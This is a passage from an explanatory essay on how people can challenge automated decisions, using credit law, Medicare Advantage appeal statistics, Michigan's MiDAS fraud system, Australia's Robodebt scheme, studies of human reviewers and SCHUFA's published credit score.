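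The California rules may not help the loan applicant, even though they mention lending. The state privacy law they implement exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy, which probably includes her bank's file on her. Colorado's law could help her more, if it covers her bank, because it would still apply even if a loan officer signed the decision.

### What each route reaches

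| Route | The data about her | The quantity the model predicts | The model | The threshold | Whether the decision followed the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due process, against public bodies | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if its results are arbitrary | Rarely | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act notice | Only as a clue | No | Main factors only | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Yes, if an agency supplied them | No | Rarely | No | Rarely |
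| Discrimination law | Only if errors harm a protected group | If it harms a protected group | If it harms a protected group | If it harms a protected group | If exceptions harm a protected group |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Possibly, from the records |
| California, from 2027 | Only through an appeal | Depends on the reviewer | Explanation, and sometimes an appeal | Depends on the reviewer | Explanation, and sometimes an appeal |

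Discrimination law applies to most of the five disputes, because almost any part of a selection process can disadvantage a protected group. It does not help someone who was disadvantaged only by how a bank defined repayment, and a short credit history is not a protected characteristic under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

The loan applicant could argue that the model's treatment of short histories disadvantages people of certain national origins, since the act does prohibit discrimination on that basis. There are legal doubts about disparate impact claims in lending, and she would also need data on how the bank's applicants differ by national origin. The bank may not have that data either, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, sex or national origin on loans other than mortgages. An expert would have to estimate it from names and addresses.

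## Do appeals correct wrong scores?

A right to challenge a decision only helps people who use it, and most people don't. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the American programme in which private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to people over 65. Insurers must approve many treatments before they pay for them. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Only 11.5% of those refusals were appealed, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones that were.

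### What a reversal rate measures

It is tempting to conclude that four in five refusals were wrong. But the 80.7% describes only the refusals that someone appealed. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one leaves a correct decision in place, the error rate among all refusals is

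e = a·r + (1 − a)·u = 0.093 + 0.885u.

Between 9.3% and 97.8% of all refusals were wrong, depending on whether none (u = 0) or all (u = 1) of the unappealed refusals were wrong. The appeals cannot narrow this range, because u concerns people who never appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make u lower than 80.7%. However, some patients with strong cases will be too ill to appeal or won't know that they can.

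Successful appeals don't always correct an error. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, in which case the insurer may have decided correctly with the information it had. The success rate varies between insurers, from 51.0% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, a government-run program that requires approval for far fewer services, 28.7% of first appeals succeeded in 2022. The figures cover every refusal, whether or not software played a part.

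To find out how often unappealed decisions are wrong, someone has to re-examine them. Michigan did this after its fraud detection system had accused tens of thousands of people.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraudulent claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed sequences of rules rather than estimating probabilities.

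MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the income claimants reported. Employers could report wages by the quarter. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an appeal court's opinion, says that rules for spreading income over time produced many false alarms. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Her employer reports $7,800 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so she appears to have hidden $600 in every week she claimed.

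MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the facts behind the suspicion. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper, and if she missed the deadline, the system decided against her by default. Some answers also triggered an automatic finding of fraud, according to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. The agency then stopped her benefits and imposed a penalty of four times the disputed amount, which it could take from her wages or tax refunds.

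The burden of proof therefore fell on the claimant, who had to disprove an accusation without knowing what it was based on. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the findings when people challenged them. The state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

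The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, which concerned 49,910 people. Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| How the case was decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
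| On appeal | 4,955 | Already resolved |

People had appealed only about 7% of the findings. Of the 62,784 they had not appealed, the agency reversed roughly 44,100, or 70%. The state auditor had reported that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Applying that result to every case would have put the error rate too high, at 92%, but assuming that everyone who didn't appeal was guilty would have been much less accurate.

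These reversals concern fraud, and did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In most of them, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The distinction mattered because a fraud finding would have added a $2,000 penalty to a mistaken overpayment of $500.

The automatic findings ended in 2015 after public criticism. That autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's results, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In 2022 the state's highest court ruled four to three that people could claim damages for a breach of due process if state law gave them no other remedy, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the problems came to light, a court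 approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. By then, some of those accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar arithmetic. From 2015, the government spread the income in people's tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly reports no income for the other half. His income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while out of work.

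He then had to explain the difference, or the government would decide he owed a debt. This often meant finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to obtain these documents itself.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

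Some Australians appealed and won, unlike most people accused in Michigan. Terry Carney, a longstanding member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, repeatedly ruled that averaged income was too weak to prove a debt and that recipients were not responsible for supplying payslips. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Carney said the department usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, but it never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unenforceable. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that Carney's hearings were private and the decisions were not published. People with the same kind of debt therefore had little chance of learning that others had won.

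Each ruling could cancel one debt while the department kept using the same method for everyone else. The scheme ended only after more public pressure and litigation. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and settled a class action.

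That settlement was worth about A$112 million. A royal commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, including evidence about what officials knew. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation. The last individual payments are due by the end of July 2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

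Both systems were simple enough to understand. A claimant who had seen the division by 13 weeks or 26 fortnights could have found the fault with a calculator. But people in Michigan could not see the basis of the accusation, and even people in Australia who found and proved the fault could not get it corrected for others.

### Reviewers who can see the score

European law gives many people a right to human intervention, on the assumption that a person will notice what the software missed. The Michigan review gives this some support, since fraud findings that had gone to an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed as those made by the computer alone. But the cases sent to investigators may have been different to begin with, and the agency still later reversed about 9,900 of the findings investigators had handled.

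Experimental results are mixed. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict how risky criminal defendants were, and showed some of them a computed risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor at judging when they or the score were right, a judgment that reviewers need to make.

People may trust advice too much, whoever gives it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that found no evidence that participants followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The researchers did not find this pattern among civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a national scandal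 over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

The most encouraging result comes from real work at an American child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had led the software to show staff some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could also check the score against what callers told them and against other records.

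A loan officer reviewing the bank's refusal needs the same advantage, such as a letter from the car lender confirming that the applicant has paid off the loan. The bank could also ask the officer to read the applicant's evidence and write down an opinion before looking at the score. However, these studies tested people making a first decision, and someone hearing an appeal has the benefit of being told where the error is supposed to be.

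### Explanations can discourage appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found that explanations can make people less inclined to appeal AI-assisted decisions. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

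*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results on a seven-point scale. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the gain in trust to people feeling that the court respected them.

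The release presents this as good news for courts, which it is if the people who give up would have lost anyway. But a polite and accurate explanation of a wrong decision could also persuade someone to accept it. The participants had only imagined the ruling, so they had no facts of their own to check the explanation against. The loan applicant has such facts, so an explanation that mentions the 35% would probably make her more likely to appeal. A vaguer one might only make her trust the bank more.

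People's intentions are also a poor guide to whether they will appeal. Even when given an explanation, the average participant was slightly inclined to appeal, but patients or those acting for them appealed only about one in nine Medicare Advantage refusals.

### What happened when SCHUFA published its score

A more ambitious kind of disclosure lets people calculate the score themselves, as SCHUFA has done since March 2026. SCHUFA replaced about 250 pieces of data with twelve criteria and opened free accounts where people can see their data and score. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA said 83% of consumers would stay in the same creditworthiness class, 9% would move up and 8% would move down. If those shares apply to all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down.

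*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the consumer federation vzbv, describes complaints that German advice centres received in the new score's first months. Some people still couldn't tell why their score had changed, but many complaints were about the criteria. One person had lost points for changing providers to save money. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old man objected that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risks.

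Publication seems to have helped people dispute what the score measures, as well as how SCHUFA calculated it. One man with no debts and more than €300,000 in liquid savings had a score of 695. Savings are not among the twelve criteria, so he could check every point and find no mistake, but he had good reason to say the score misjudged him.

Consumers who dispute a score or the data behind it can struggle to get anyone to act. One who asked for a review was told that the score was correct and could not be changed. Another wrote to SCHUFA in early April to request information and a correction, and had received no answer by 3 May. A third had to pay for an official certificate to correct the recorded age of his address. Publishing more of the scoring formula would not solve these procedural problems.

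vzbv selected especially striking complaints and warns that they do not show how often any of this happens. To find out whether the new score is more accurate than the old one, someone would have to compare both with how people later paid their debts.

### What a working procedure contains

Suppose the loan applicant tells her bank in writing that she has paid off the car loan. Her appeal can succeed only if the bank has kept the records it needs to repeat the calculation with her true ratio. The Michigan agency could not support its accusations when people challenged them.

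She also needs to know what would make her appeal succeed. The bank could require a corrected score above 0.80. But it would need other standards for evidence the model cannot use, such as a new employment contract, and for cases where equally good models disagree. Otherwise two officers could hear the same appeal and reach opposite results, and she could not show that either was wrong.

The reviewer who hears an appeal must be able to look at all the evidence and change the result. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't answer to whoever made the first decision. Carney was independent and could set aside a debt, but had no power to stop the scheme.

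If the applicant wins, the bank should offer the loan on the terms she would have received originally, correct the entry and tell the company that supplied it. If debt collection continues during a dispute, a person can lose her home before she wins. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it.

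The bank should then look for other people with the same problem. If the car lender failed to report that one customer had paid off her loan, it may have failed to report others. The bank can search its files for loans from that lender that should have ended, and rescore anyone it refused. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme similarly proposed that agencies identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. If this had been the practice in 2017, Carney's rulings could have helped hundreds of thousands of people.

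Two well-known proposals cover different parts of such a procedure. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, ask what kind of legal right people should have. They distinguish detailed rules from general standards, and laws that mainly provide a procedure from laws that also establish substantive rights. This gives four models, which for the applicant might look like this:

| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and substantive rights |
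|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | A second officer must reread her file within 30 days | The officer must also approve her if her corrected score is above 0.80 |
| General standard | The bank must give her a fair chance to object | The bank must also not refuse her because of inaccurate data |

A detailed rule is easier for her to enforce because she can point to a missed deadline. A general standard can cover problems that nobody foresaw, but the bank will often decide what it means. The GDPR's Article 22 right to contest a decision falls mostly in the bottom left of the table, which helps explain why it gives her so little guidance on how to win.

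*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework, based on earlier research, that lists features a system should have, including safeguards, explanations, a way to request human review and tools that let outsiders examine it. It also lists practices for the people who build and run the system, such as checking its quality after it is in use. Alfrink and colleagues want systems to be open to challenge throughout their life, whereas Kaminski and Urban concentrate on what happens after a system has made a decision about someone.

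Robodebt shows why an institution needs both a right to appeal and a practice of learning from the appeals it loses. Australians had a tribunal, a procedure and substantive law on their side, which is much of what Kaminski and Urban recommend. But the department did not routinely treat the appeals it lost as evidence of a fault in the system. Alfrink and colleagues' framework would make this part of running the system, but a framework for designers cannot force an unwilling department to do it. No one has tested either proposal by comparing how many wrong decisions institutions reverse with and without it.

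### People who never appeal

A serious objection to relying on appeals is that they put the work on the people least able to do it. Someone who has just lost a job may have no money for a lawyer, no stable address and little energy for official letters. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that some people who received Robodebt letters could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Better-off people are more likely to keep old payslips and to know someone who can help. So an institution could run an excellent appeals desk and still mainly correct the errors that affect confident people.

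The Michigan figures support the objection. The agency reversed about 44,100 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, almost nine times the total number of appeals. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only a small share of the wrong findings.

Making appeals easier is part of the answer. The royal commission asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when it decides their funding. An institution can also take on more of the burden of proof. If the Australian department had been required to obtain the payslips before claiming a debt, many people would not have needed to appeal.

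Institutions can also check decisions that nobody challenges. An insurer could have independent doctors review a random sample of 400 unappealed refusals each year. If they found 30% were wrong, the true share among all its unappealed refusals would probably be within about five percentage points of that. For an insurer with Medicare Advantage's average appeal figures, the formula above would then give an error rate of about 36% among all refusals. The insurer would also learn which kinds of refusal to re-examine in full.

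Individual appeals are still necessary. A sample would probably miss a rare fault such as the false car loan, and appeals can alert an institution to problems its own checks aren't designed to find. But the objection is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone.

When an institution finds a fault that affected many people, it can correct their cases without waiting for each person to ask. Australia did this when it reduced the debts to zero, but it required people to register for compensation, even though the government already had records of whose money it had taken. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told people they would receive nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026, though the judge later accepted those who registered by 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS.
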